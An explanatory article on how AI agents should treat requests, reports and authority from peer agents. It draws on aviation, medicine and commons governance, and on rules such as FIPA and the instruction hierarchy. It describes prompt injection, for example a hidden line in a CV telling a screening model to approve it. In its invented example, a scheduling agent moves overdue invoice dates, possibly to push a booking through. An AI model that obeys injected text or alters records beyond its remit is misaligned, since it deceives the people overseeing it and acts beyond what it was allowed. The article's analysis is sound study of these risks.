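# Norms for requests and deference between AI agents

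## Requests, authority and deference between agents

An AI *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as email, files or code. Agents increasingly work alongside and message one another. One agent might ask another to look up a figure, pass on a conclusion, or request a change to a file that only the other can edit. Norms for requests and deference are the expectations, written or habitual, about how an agent should treat such messages and the agents that send them. Human workplaces have long had such norms, but most of those for AI agents are still unsettled.

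### Agents, principals and peers

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model as more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. It does not count a system without the cycle as an agent, which excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

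A *principal* is a person, organisation or agent whose instructions an agent ought to follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests a model should weigh without acting on their behalf. For example, a client whose invoices appear in a company's ledger is a third party to the agent that keeps the ledger. The agent should not harm the client, but it need not follow the client's instructions.

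In this invented example, a firm that fits out shops and offices runs two agents. The scheduling agent books jobs and answers to the sales manager. The finance agent keeps the ledger, can see every client's account, and answers to the financial controller. Calloway, a café chain, wants a £40,000 refit and sixty days to pay. On Monday the scheduling agent asks the finance agent for Calloway's payment history, and on Tuesday it writes that it is safe to extend credit to Calloway. On Wednesday the finance agent sees in the ledger's change log that the scheduling agent has moved the due dates on three overdue Calloway invoices, which no longer show as late.

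The two agents in this story are peers. A *peer* is an agent with no authority over the agent it addresses. The word describes a relation between two agents, so the scheduling agent could be the finance agent's peer and another agent's boss. Which role it has depends on how the agents came into contact.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent (the orchestrator) splits a large task into pieces and hands them to subagents. Rank is fairly clear here. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, the orchestrator is a principal for its subagents, and it treats what they send back as information, not instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats handing over a task as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability together.

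Agents also meet when their owners do business with each other. If Calloway had a purchasing agent, that agent might negotiate the price of the refit with the firm's scheduling agent. They would represent different principals, and each would have a reason to slant what it told the other. How much anyone can do about a bad actor depends on who governs the system where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. The firm can inspect and switch off both of its own agents, but not Calloway's.

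Agents may also share a workspace, such as a code repository, a folder or a ledger. They may not have been introduced, and one can read a note in a file without knowing who wrote it. The finance and scheduling agents have the same owner and write to the same ledger, but nobody has put either in charge of the other. This is awkward for current systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the other as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and there is no clear hierarchy.

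### Four kinds of message

Much of what follows turns on telling apart four things that an agent may find in its inbox.

| Kind of message | Example, as the finance agent might receive it | What the finance agent has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The controller writes: "Move the Calloway due dates to 30 June." | How to carry it out, and whether anything forbids it |
| Information request | The scheduling agent writes: "Can you send me Calloway's payment history?" | Whether to disclose it, and how much |
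| Action request | The scheduling agent writes: "Move the Calloway due dates to 30 June." | Whether to do it at all |
| Report | The scheduling agent writes: "Calloway is safe to extend credit to." | Whether to believe it |

An *information request* is a request for an agent to disclose something it knows or can look up. An *action request* is a request for it to do something, such as change a file or run a test. A report is a claim about the world, and an instruction comes from a principal with the authority to give it.

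Linguists had tools for part of this sorting long before language models. *Draft of DAMSL* (Allen and Core, 1997), a manual for labelling dialogue, gives a quick test for each type. If the listener could sensibly reply "That's not true", the speaker has made a statement. If the listener could sensibly reply "I can't do that" or "I can't tell you", the speaker is trying to influence what the listener does next. The manual divides this second group into requests for information and requests for any other action. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to messages that current agents write to one another.

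Grammar is a poor guide to a message's category. "Can you open the door" has the form of a question about ability, but people use it to get the door opened. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example "The window is open", which may inform, warn about the cold or ask someone to shut it, depending on the occasion. Tuesday's message, "Calloway is safe to extend credit to", is likewise phrased as a report, but an agent that wants a booking to go through probably also means "please extend the credit". A finance agent will file the message away if it notices only the report, but may raise the limit without considering whether the claim is true if it notices only the request.

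In the table, the controller and the scheduling agent send exactly the same words about the due dates, but the controller's message is an instruction and the scheduling agent's is a request. Allen and Core's scheme does not try to separate the two, and can give a command, a suggestion and a plea the same label. The difference is the sender's *authority*, the standing to make an action permitted or required for another agent by saying so. When the controller writes "Calloway has credit up to £40,000", Calloway has it from that moment. Philosophers of language call this a declaration, an utterance that changes an institutional state, as *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the idea. When the scheduling agent writes the same sentence, it is only making a report, which may well be false.

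Authority is also limited to particular subjects. A sales manager may be able to decide which job goes first but have no power over credit limits. Relaying an instruction does not automatically transfer the authority behind it. If the scheduling agent writes, "The controller wants the due dates moved," the finance agent has received only a report that the controller gave an instruction. It can check with the controller, and for a change to the accounts it probably should. Developers have begun to write rules about who holds authority over an agent and whether one agent can pass it on to another, but these rules leave a fair amount to judgement.

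### Why a language model mixes them up

A human clerk can tell sources apart by how they arrive. The controller's instruction comes in person or from a known address, the client's letter comes in an envelope, and the ledger is a separate object on the desk. A language model has one long text, its *context*, which holds everything it can currently take into account. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists its possible contents: the operator's standing instructions, a configuration file, the user's messages, the output of a tool, and notes the agent saved in an earlier session. Any of these can contain a sentence phrased as a command.

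Developers assign each stretch of text a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to rank system text above user text and user text above tool output. But the model has to pick up these roles from the text it processes. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models recognise roles through insecure features, so a passage can be mistaken for text with a different role. Laddha and colleagues point out that competing sources normally differ in position, role and label all at once, so it is hard to know which of these a model is responding to when it obeys a source.

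Older software does not have this weakness to the same degree. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database query in a form that guarantees the database will never run a customer's entry as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it processes both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next piece. In the article's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may act on the line anyway. Security specialists call this kind of attack *prompt injection*.

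He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The finance agent fits this description fairly well. It can open every account, and the scheduling agent, which perhaps cannot, can try to use that access by sending it a message. Most such requests are legitimate, since the finance agent is there to handle requests from other agents.

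David C passes on a suggestion from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This seems clearly right for email from strangers. Applied literally between colleagues, it would protect the ledger but prevent the finance agent from helping, because the agent would lose access to Calloway's account as soon as it read a colleague's question about it. Some judgement about individual requests therefore seems unavoidable between peers, although ordinary software can still prevent the model from making the most dangerous decisions. For instance, the ledger could refuse any change to a credit limit that lacks the controller's own sign-off, however persuasive the message that prompted it.

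Designers of earlier, rule-based agent systems had agents label their messages. Bădică and colleagues describe formal languages in which every message carried an explicit tag, such as "request" or "inform", so the receiver never had to guess the sender's intent. Those languages were rigid because all the agents had to share a vocabulary in advance, and plain text has largely replaced them. A tag would clarify whether a message was a report or a request, but it would not show whether the sender had authority, since a sender can attach the tag "instruction" to anything.

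### Believing and obeying

*Deference* means adopting another's assessment, or acting on it, in place of one's own. In everyday use, the word covers both belief and obedience: an agent may defer because it thinks the other knows better, or because the other has the authority to decide. Either kind can occur without the other.

Suppose the controller tells the finance agent to refuse Calloway credit, but the finance agent thinks, based on the ledger, that Calloway would pay. The finance agent should refuse the credit. It can also tell the controller that it disagrees, and carrying out the decision gives it no reason to change its estimate. Suppose instead that the scheduling agent convinces the finance agent that Calloway is safe. The finance agent still isn't entitled to raise the limit if that is the controller's job, because being right about a client doesn't give a peer the authority to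 commit the firm's money.

Confusing the two does damage that can take a while to surface. If the finance agent records "Calloway: poor risk" only because the controller said no, the next agent to open the file will mistake a decision for a finding. The opposite mistake is worse. The finance agent takes the scheduling agent's word and writes "Calloway: low risk" in its own notes without naming the source. A week later, the scheduling agent reads those notes and finds what looks like independent support for its own opinion.

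Deference also comes in degrees. Suppose the finance agent, using only the ledger, puts the chance that Calloway fails to pay at 20%, and the scheduling agent puts it at 4%. If the finance agent defers fully, it works with 4%. If it defers partially, it might move to 12%, or keep its 20% and use the scheduling agent's estimate only to settle close decisions. How far it should move depends on how accurate each agent is and how much their errors overlap. An agent can also hedge in its actions, for example by proposing £10,000 of credit when the client wanted £40,000.

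An agent defers when it accepts a conclusion without examining the grounds for it. If the scheduling agent forwards a letter from Calloway's bank and the finance agent revises its estimate after reading it, the finance agent has mostly used its own judgement, though it is still taking the scheduling agent's word that the letter is genuine. Agents cannot avoid deference altogether. If the finance agent had to redo all the work it received, the firm would gain little from having a second agent.

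### What to grant, whom to believe, what to do about an unsafe member

Monday's message is a hard case for deciding *which requests an agent should grant*. The scheduling agent has a plausible use for the payment history, and refusing would hold up a job. But the history is confidential to Calloway and the firm, and the finance agent cannot take it back after sending it. Instead of granting or refusing the whole request, the finance agent could send only the average number of days by which Calloway pays late, or ask what the figures are for. It could also *escalate*, which means passing a question or concern to a human or a higher authority instead of settling it alone. Escalation is often the safest choice for a single hard case, but it is a poor habit because the controller has limited attention. Reid and colleagues count oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the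 dangers of multi-agent systems. An action request calls for even more care. If the scheduling agent had asked the finance agent to move the due dates, the finance agent would have been the one altering the accounts and answerable for the change.

Tuesday's message raises the question of when an agent should put a peer's judgement above its own. The answer depends largely on what the scheduling agent knows. If its verdict rests only on the history the finance agent sent it the day before, it is offering a second reading of the same figures, with no new facts. If it has been corresponding with Calloway about three new branches, it may know something the ledger does not show. Its goal of filling the calendar could also bias its view of a paying client, even if it does not intend to mislead.

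Wednesday's discovery raises the hardest question, which is what a group of agents should do about a member that behaves unsafely. The change log shows which agent moved the dates, but not why. Perhaps the sales manager agreed an extension with Calloway and told the scheduling agent to enter it, or perhaps the overdue invoices were blocking the booking and the agent moved the dates to unblock it. The finance agent could ask for an explanation, stop sharing data in the meantime, or take the log to the controller. It could also use a *sanction*, a cost imposed on an agent for breaking a norm, such as lost credit, reduced access or exclusion. Bădică and colleagues describe older agent systems in which either special monitoring agents had the power to fine or exclude others, or ordinary agents punished violations they detected themselves.

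Neither carries over easily. A sanction deters only if its target has something to lose, and today's agents, as Anthropic puts it, have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The finance agent is also a peer of the scheduling agent and has no authority over it, so if it locks the scheduling agent out of the ledger on its own initiative, it is using a power that nobody gave it. If the sales manager did approve the extension, the finance agent will have disrupted the firm's work on a false suspicion.

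The three questions are also connected. After Wednesday, the finance agent has reason to recheck Tuesday's assurance, which came from an agent that edits the records its claims depend on. It should also check the times in the log. If the first due date changed before Monday, the payment history it sent out was already wrong, and it should send a correction to everyone who received it.

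## How human organisations handle requests, dissent and unsafe colleagues

Office workers have difficulties with each other like those the finance agent has with the scheduling agent. Intelligence agencies, airlines, hospitals and farming villages have all had to settle who may ask for what, whose judgement prevails, and what to do about a dangerous member. Some of their solutions failed badly enough to prompt investigations, which left unusually good records.

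### Need to know

Intelligence agencies treat requests for information with suspicion by default. Under the "need to know" rule, an officer who wants to see a secret must have a security clearance and also show that the job requires it. This limits how much any one spy or careless employee can give away.

The US government's 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that the rule did too much harm. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies sent information through a restricted channel that did not reach the people who could have used it, or someone asked for information and the holder could not share it.

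The commissioners' main objection was that need to know works only if somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst who doesn't know a record exists cannot ask for it or show a need for it. They also thought the incentives were lopsided, because officers risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing the wrong thing but risked nothing for withholding something useful. Anyone writing rules for AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. If a developer penalises an agent for every leak and never for an unnecessary refusal, the agent will probably learn to refuse.

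The Commission proposed separating each report's content from the sources and methods behind it, and circulating the content first in its "most shareable, but still meaningful, form". Users in any agency could search for that version and then query for more detail. Whether they received it would depend on the network's rules, and each query would leave a record of who had looked. The finance agent could likewise send only Calloway's average delay at first, then individual invoices once the scheduling agent explained why it needed them.

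Congress took up part of this in a 2004 law that, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts, mandated steps towards an "Information Sharing Environment" for terrorism-related intelligence. But wider access also increases the risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables that she had copied from a shared government network. The Commission had acknowledged that spies remained a real threat, but it was investigating a failure to connect information, so most of its examples were of too little sharing. An inquiry into the Manning leak would have collected examples of too much. The proposal for staged disclosure holds up fairly well against both sets of examples because it doesn't require sharing everything with everyone, though it does depend on someone reading the access records and being able to act on misuse.

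### The zone of indifference

Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order carries authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. In his account, people accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests.

Taken literally, this would make every instruction a negotiation. Barnard argued that it doesn't because subordinates have a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders they carry out without consciously questioning the authority behind them. A bookkeeper will sort invoices by date when a manager asks, but will stop and think if asked to backdate one, because that order falls outside the zone.

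Incentives can widen the zone, according to a summary of Barnard on Managers-Net, a management reference site. People who get a lot from an organisation will generally put up with more before they question orders. Barnard also thought that colleagues help keep the zone wide, because everyone who depends on the organisation loses something when members contest routine orders.

Barnard was generalising from his experience as a manager, so his book offers a way of thinking about obedience rather than measurements of it. The zone is still useful for agents, and Tomašev and colleagues have applied it to them. A finance agent that deliberated over every request to look up an invoice number would be nearly useless. But a harmful request can look routine. "Move the due dates to 30 June" resembles many harmless edits, so an agent that sorts requests by how ordinary they sound will let it through.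 It would be safer to define the zone by what an action can do, so that it includes looking up an invoice number but excludes changing a date that determines whether a client counts as overdue. Barnard was also describing orders from superiors, so his account gives an agent less reason to comply automatically with a peer.

### Flight 173 and crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a jolt. The lights that should have confirmed that the main gear had locked did not come on. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and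 burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave it roughly an hour. After an hour and three minutes, it ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

The two other men in the cockpit had talked about fuel several times. AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the board's report, gives the exchanges with their times. At 17:48 the first officer asked the captain what the fuel gauge showed, and the captain answered "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the captain asked the flight engineer to work out the landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. The engineer objected: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He was right, because fifteen minutes would burn about 3,300 pounds and leave about 1,700. But he then supplied a figure based on 3,000 pounds, and a minute later the captain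 told him to inform the company that they would land with about 4,000.

At 18:02, about five nautical miles from the airport, the engineer reported 3,000 pounds of fuel left, "and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and went on to explain what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown. At 220 pounds a minute, the fuel would last less than fourteen minutes, but nobody worked this out aloud. They flew away from the airport and were about seventeen nautical miles out when the captain decided to land and an engine began to fail. When he asked why, the first officer told him it was fuel.

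The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him. It named as a contributing factor that the other two crew members either didn't fully grasp the danger or didn't get their concern across, but it could not say which. If the engineer had not worked out how little time remained, encouragement to speak up would not have been enough, because he first needed to do the arithmetic. If he had worked it out, he deferred to the captain despite having better information than the captain did.

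United's operations manual already required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, so that he understood the situation. The engineer arguably complied, since he reported the quantity of fuel, but he didn't state the consequence or the action it called for. In the terms used earlier for messages between agents, he made a report when the situation also needed an action request.

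The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach the rest of the crew to be assertive. This became part of *crew resource management* (CRM), training that aims to make use of everything the crew knows. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces CRM to a NASA workshop in 1979 and dates the first comprehensive American course to 1981, at United Airlines. The early courses borrowed from corporate management seminars. They urged junior crew to be more assertive without defining what that meant in a cockpit, and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses dealt with briefings, decisions and other flight tasks, and some airlines added the required behaviour to their checklists.

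*Graded assertiveness* is a more definite form of this advice, in which the speaker starts mildly and becomes more direct each time the response is inadequate. One widely taught version, PACE, is named after the initials of its four steps. The last column of the table gives invented examples for flight 173.

| Step | What the speaker does | What the engineer might have said |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks a question that draws attention to the problem | "How long can we hold on this fuel?" |
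| Alert | States the problem and its consequence | "We have 3,000 pounds. The engines will stop in under fourteen minutes." |
| Challenge | Disputes the plan and proposes another | "Captain, we can't keep circling. We need to turn for the runway now." |
| Emergency | Takes, or calls for, immediate action to prevent the harm | "Declare an emergency. First officer, turn us in." |

Most of the crew's remarks were probes. The engineer's "Not enough" was closer to an alert, and nobody challenged the plan until an engine had failed. The gradual start is useful because the speaker may be wrong. If the captain had known of fuel that the gauges did not show, a quick question would have revealed it. At the final step, a junior member stops advising and starts acting against the commander's decision. An organisation that wants anyone to take this step has to give them the authority beforehand.

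Helmreich and colleagues explain that accident rates cannot show whether CRM prevents accidents, because crashes are too rare and courses too varied. Observers on ordinary flights did find that crews behaved differently afterwards when their training included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Even with refreshers, however, pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over the following years, and a small group at every airline rejected those ideas throughout. American courses also worked poorly in countries where people are reluctant to question a superior.

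The evidence has not improved much since. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, in which trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour. Neither review could show whether the training made organisations safer. Advocates often cite a United DC-10 that lost its hydraulics over Iowa in 1989, where the crew and an off-duty captain worked together to reach Sioux City and almost 200 people survived. But one good outcome can't show how much the training contributed.

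There is also reason to doubt that silence is the usual problem. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that somebody had spoken up about a hazard in all but two. Earlier studies, mostly based on surveys, imagined scenarios and simulations, had suggested that people voice only about 44% of their concerns. The 2021 study covers only accidents and so leaves out flights that a timely warning saved, which means it does not show that speaking up is useless. It also found that speaking up and listening changed over the decades, which Noort and colleagues took as partial evidence for crew resource management (CRM), but only where crews were less accepting of inequalities in power.

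Research has since paid more attention to the listener. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) compares responses to warnings in 45 transcripts of crashes and near misses. It describes effective listeners as acting on a warning or working out what it means, and ineffective ones as dismissing it or engaging only for show. The captain's "Okay" at 18:02 looks like ineffective listening. This suggests that if agents have a duty to raise concerns, recipients need a matching duty to respond. An agent that receives a warning could be required to state what follows from it and what it will do differently, rather than just acknowledge it.

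### Reporting an unfit doctor

The flight engineer had to press a concern with the person who was making the mistake. Doctors who learn that a colleague is drunk at work, or no longer competent, can instead go to someone with authority over that colleague. The American Medical Association's code of ethics obliges them to report the colleague, and many US states require it by law.

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 2010) reports a 2009 survey of a random sample of US doctors in seven specialties. Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 replied. Among those who replied, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report all significantly impaired or incompetent colleagues. Seventeen percent, or 309 doctors, had direct personal knowledge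 of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice during the previous three years. Of those 309, 67% had reported the colleague to a relevant authority in the most recent case.

About a third of the 309 doctors who knew did not report, although their profession explicitly requires them to. DesRoches and colleagues asked all 309 whether particular reasons had kept them from reporting at any time in those three years, and let them choose more than one.

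| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be excessively punished | 9% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

The last figure comes from a summary of the survey in American Medical News (2010).

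The most common reason doctors don't report an unsafe colleague is that each reasonably assumes another witness already has, not that they are afraid or disloyal. If they all assume this, nobody reports. A group of agents that can all read the same change log could fail in the same way, unless one of them is responsible for reporting or each can see whether a report already exists.

Reporting also varied with the doctor's position. About three quarters of the doctors in hospitals and medical schools reported the colleague, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may fear losing the referrals they depend on. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported less often than graduates of American ones (45% compared with 73%). The gap between doctors from underrepresented minorities and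 other doctors was similar, though only 27 minority doctors in the sample knew of a case. Doctors with less secure standing may have more to fear from a complaint, but the survey did not test this explanation.

These figures come from the doctors' own accounts, and people tend to understate their failures, so DesRoches and colleagues treat their estimate of non-reporting as a minimum. They also couldn't check whether the colleagues whom doctors considered unfit were in fact unfit, and some may only have favoured a different treatment. A commentator in NEJM Clinician argued similarly that incompetence is not always clear-cut and that some of the silence may reflect honest uncertainty. If so, a 100% reporting rate would be the wrong target, because it would include many mistaken accusations. The remedies DesRoches and colleagues propose seem sensible either way. They want reporting systems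 to keep the reporter's identity confidential and tell the reporter what happened afterwards, and outside bodies to take a larger part.

### Ostrom's villages

Nine percent of the doctors had kept quiet at least once because they expected the punishment to be excessive. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had largely avoided this problem. She was interested in resources that many people share and can easily exhaust, such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had managed such a resource for generations with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles:

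1. Everyone knows the limits of the resource and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are either users themselves or answerable to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated: they depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances.
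6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Outside governments respect the members' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups run local affairs within larger bodies.

According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed cases usually lack these features. This comparison of existing communities can't prove that adopting the principles would rescue a failing one, because successful communities may have had other advantages, such as neighbours who already trusted one another. Researchers have nevertheless applied the principles well beyond pastures, including to interpret a swarm of AI agents.

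Her account of common lands in Japan, which draws on fieldwork by Margaret McKean, shows how monitoring and sanctions worked together. Villagers could cut fodder, thatch and timber on the commons only in certain seasons. Some villages appointed detectives who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught someone cutting out of season could demand cash and saké, which the detectives kept for themselves. The village confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay it a further fine to recover the tools and the horse. The fines varied with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's willingness to make amends. The village could ostracise or banish the worst offenders, but it seldom did.

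A detective once found about thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. They were still penalised, but had to give a donation to the village school instead of the usual saké. This enforced the rule but allowed for the possibility that the headman had set the wrong date. An automatic ban for entering early would have excluded some of the village's most important members over what was partly an administrative error.

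Ostrom explains that fines can be small because most members will follow the rules as long as they believe others do too. A light penalty shows the offender and everyone else that somebody is watching. A heavy penalty can breed resentment in a cooperative member who broke a rule in a bad year. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom & 8 rules for managing the Commons* reports her observation that banning rule-breakers usually led to resentment. Mild first penalties may also make members more willing to report rule-breaking, since they know it won't ruin a neighbour.

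Monitoring takes effort, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. The Japanese villages solved this by rewarding monitors with saké. In the Swiss village of Törbel, people could graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Such rewards deal directly with the doctors' most common excuse, because a particular person is responsible for the task and gains from doing it. They also give that person a motive to invent offences.

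Quick, simple dispute resolution provides some protection. For centuries, farmers in Valencia, Spain, have taken disputes over irrigation water to a court that sits outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings. The farmers elect the officials who sit on it. These officials question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The official from the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. A farmer can therefore contest a fine in little more than a morning. The scheduling agent has no such regular way to answer an accusation that it altered the due dates.

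### What these arrangements presuppose

All of this depends on facts about people that organisers rarely have to think about, such as their lasting identity. A villager's neighbours know who was fined last year, and the offender cannot come back the next morning as somebody else. With an AI agent, it is unclear what the fine should attach to. The scheduling agent's operator could restart it, give it another name, or run twenty copies under one account. If one copy moves the due dates, a penalty on the account also affects the nineteen copies that did nothing. Penalising only the copy responsible means little if it was going to shut down that evening anyway.

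People also have *something to lose*. A pilot can lose a job, a doctor a licence, and a villager the use of the pasture. Barnard's zone of indifference also depends on this, since it widens as members receive more from the organisation. Today's agents mostly lack such a stake. Taking away an agent's access to the ledger can still be worthwhile because it prevents further damage, but that is a different purpose from deterrence. A small fine prevents nothing, so it makes sense only if it changes what somebody does next, and that somebody may have to be the agent's owner or developer.

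Graduated sanctions depend on *memory of past conduct*. The group has to know whether this is a first offence, and the offender has to remember the last one to learn from it. Many agents begin each task with no memory of earlier ones unless someone has saved notes for them. But software can keep a far more complete record than any village could, and another agent can read it in seconds. The audit trail that the 9/11 Commission wanted is comparatively easy to build for agents, as long as the agents under scrutiny cannot edit it.

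Finally, these arrangements rely on partly independent judgement. The NTSB valued the first officer and the engineer because one of them might notice something the captain missed. That protection was weak on flight 173, where all three men were preoccupied with the landing gear. Agents built on the same model may be even weaker checks on one another, since they have largely the same training and may overlook the same things. If the finance and scheduling agents run on one model and read the same ledger, their agreement that Calloway is a safe client is much weaker evidence than the agreement of two people who reached that view separately.

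## Written rules for messages from other agents

Human organisations can leave many norms unwritten because new members learn them from colleagues. An agent has only its training, its instructions and the software around it, so its designers have to write down how it should treat messages from other agents. Designers began writing such rules well before language models existed.

### The FIPA request

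The best-known early rules came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996 and completed its main standards for agent communication in 2002. The standards use a logic of beliefs and intentions to define about twenty message tags.

Suppose agent *i* wants agent *j* to perform action *a*. The core of FIPA's precondition for sending a "request" is:

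$$B_i\,\mathrm{Agent}(j,a)\;\wedge\;\neg B_i\,I_j\,\mathrm{Done}(a)$$

Here $B_i$ means "*i* believes" and $I_j$ means "*j* intends". The formula means that the sender believes the receiver is the one who would perform the action, and does not believe the receiver already intends to get it done. The scheduling agent could properly ask the finance agent to move the Calloway due dates if it thought the finance agent handled due dates and had no plans to move these. The formula doesn't address whether the sender is entitled to ask, so a controller's order and a peer's suggestion satisfy it equally well. FIPA also treats a question as a request to tell the sender something.

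The receiver can answer with *agree*, *refuse* or *not-understood*. An agree message commits the receiver to the action, and the receiver later reports whether the action succeeded or failed. A refuse message includes a reason, which helps the sender decide whether to change the request, ask another agent or give up. The receiver sends not-understood when it cannot process a message, perhaps because the message uses a vocabulary it lacks.

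FIPA's definitions suit a program that stores its beliefs and intentions as explicit entries, because the designer can make it check those entries before it sends a message. FIPA made sincerity a precondition, so an agent may send "inform" only if it believes what it is telling the receiver. But another firm's agent sees only the message, so it cannot confirm that the sender met the conditions.

Even the designer of a language model has trouble telling what it intends, because the model has no list of intentions to look up. A sentence such as "I intend to update the ledger" is also output, and it may or may not predict what the model does next. The replies remain more useful than the preconditions, because anyone who reads the log can see whether an agent refused.

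### Ranking text by where it comes from

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy* to stop language models from mistaking data for commands. The now common ranking of system, user and tool text comes from this proposal. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. It should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the ones above it.

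Wallace and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. To create compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels and trained the model to satisfy them all. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one. They treated any instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. The model became harder to hijack, even with kinds of attack that were not in its training.

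It makes sense for an agent to ignore every instruction in a web page, but less sense to ignore every instruction from a colleague. In many systems a peer's message reaches the model as the output of a tool, such as one that opens an inbox, and an agent that ignored every request it received this way could not cooperate with its peers. Another developer might put the same message in the user's slot, where it would gain a user's authority. The scheduling agent's standing may therefore depend on how a developer connected the two agents, which is a poor reason to trust it more or less. The hierarchy also provides no way to choose between two peers whose messages arrive in the same slot.

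Ranked authority has nevertheless spread. Meta expects its models to follow the hierarchy, and many developers support the same system, user and tool roles without publishing rules of their own. OpenAI has since included the ranking in a longer document about how its models should behave.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave and has them follow a "clearly defined chain of command". In that version, tool messages have no authority unless a developer or user explicitly tells the model to follow instructions from a particular source. The fit-out firm could therefore authorise the finance agent to act on the scheduling agent's requests about due dates, but otherwise those requests are only information.

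OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This list doesn't include other agents, so a copy of the same model presumably gains no authority from being a copy.

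The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the default for tool messages probably still applies. Root-level rules are at the top and come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implied preference overrides a guideline.

Under the revision, Mowshowitz reports, a GPT model should also not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. If the scheduling agent lacks permission to edit credit limits, it should not use the finance agent to make the edit. But asking someone with the right access is also how ordinary work gets done. Whether such a request is acceptable depends largely on whether the restriction was intended to prevent the change or to leave the decision to someone else, and a permission setting rarely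 records which.

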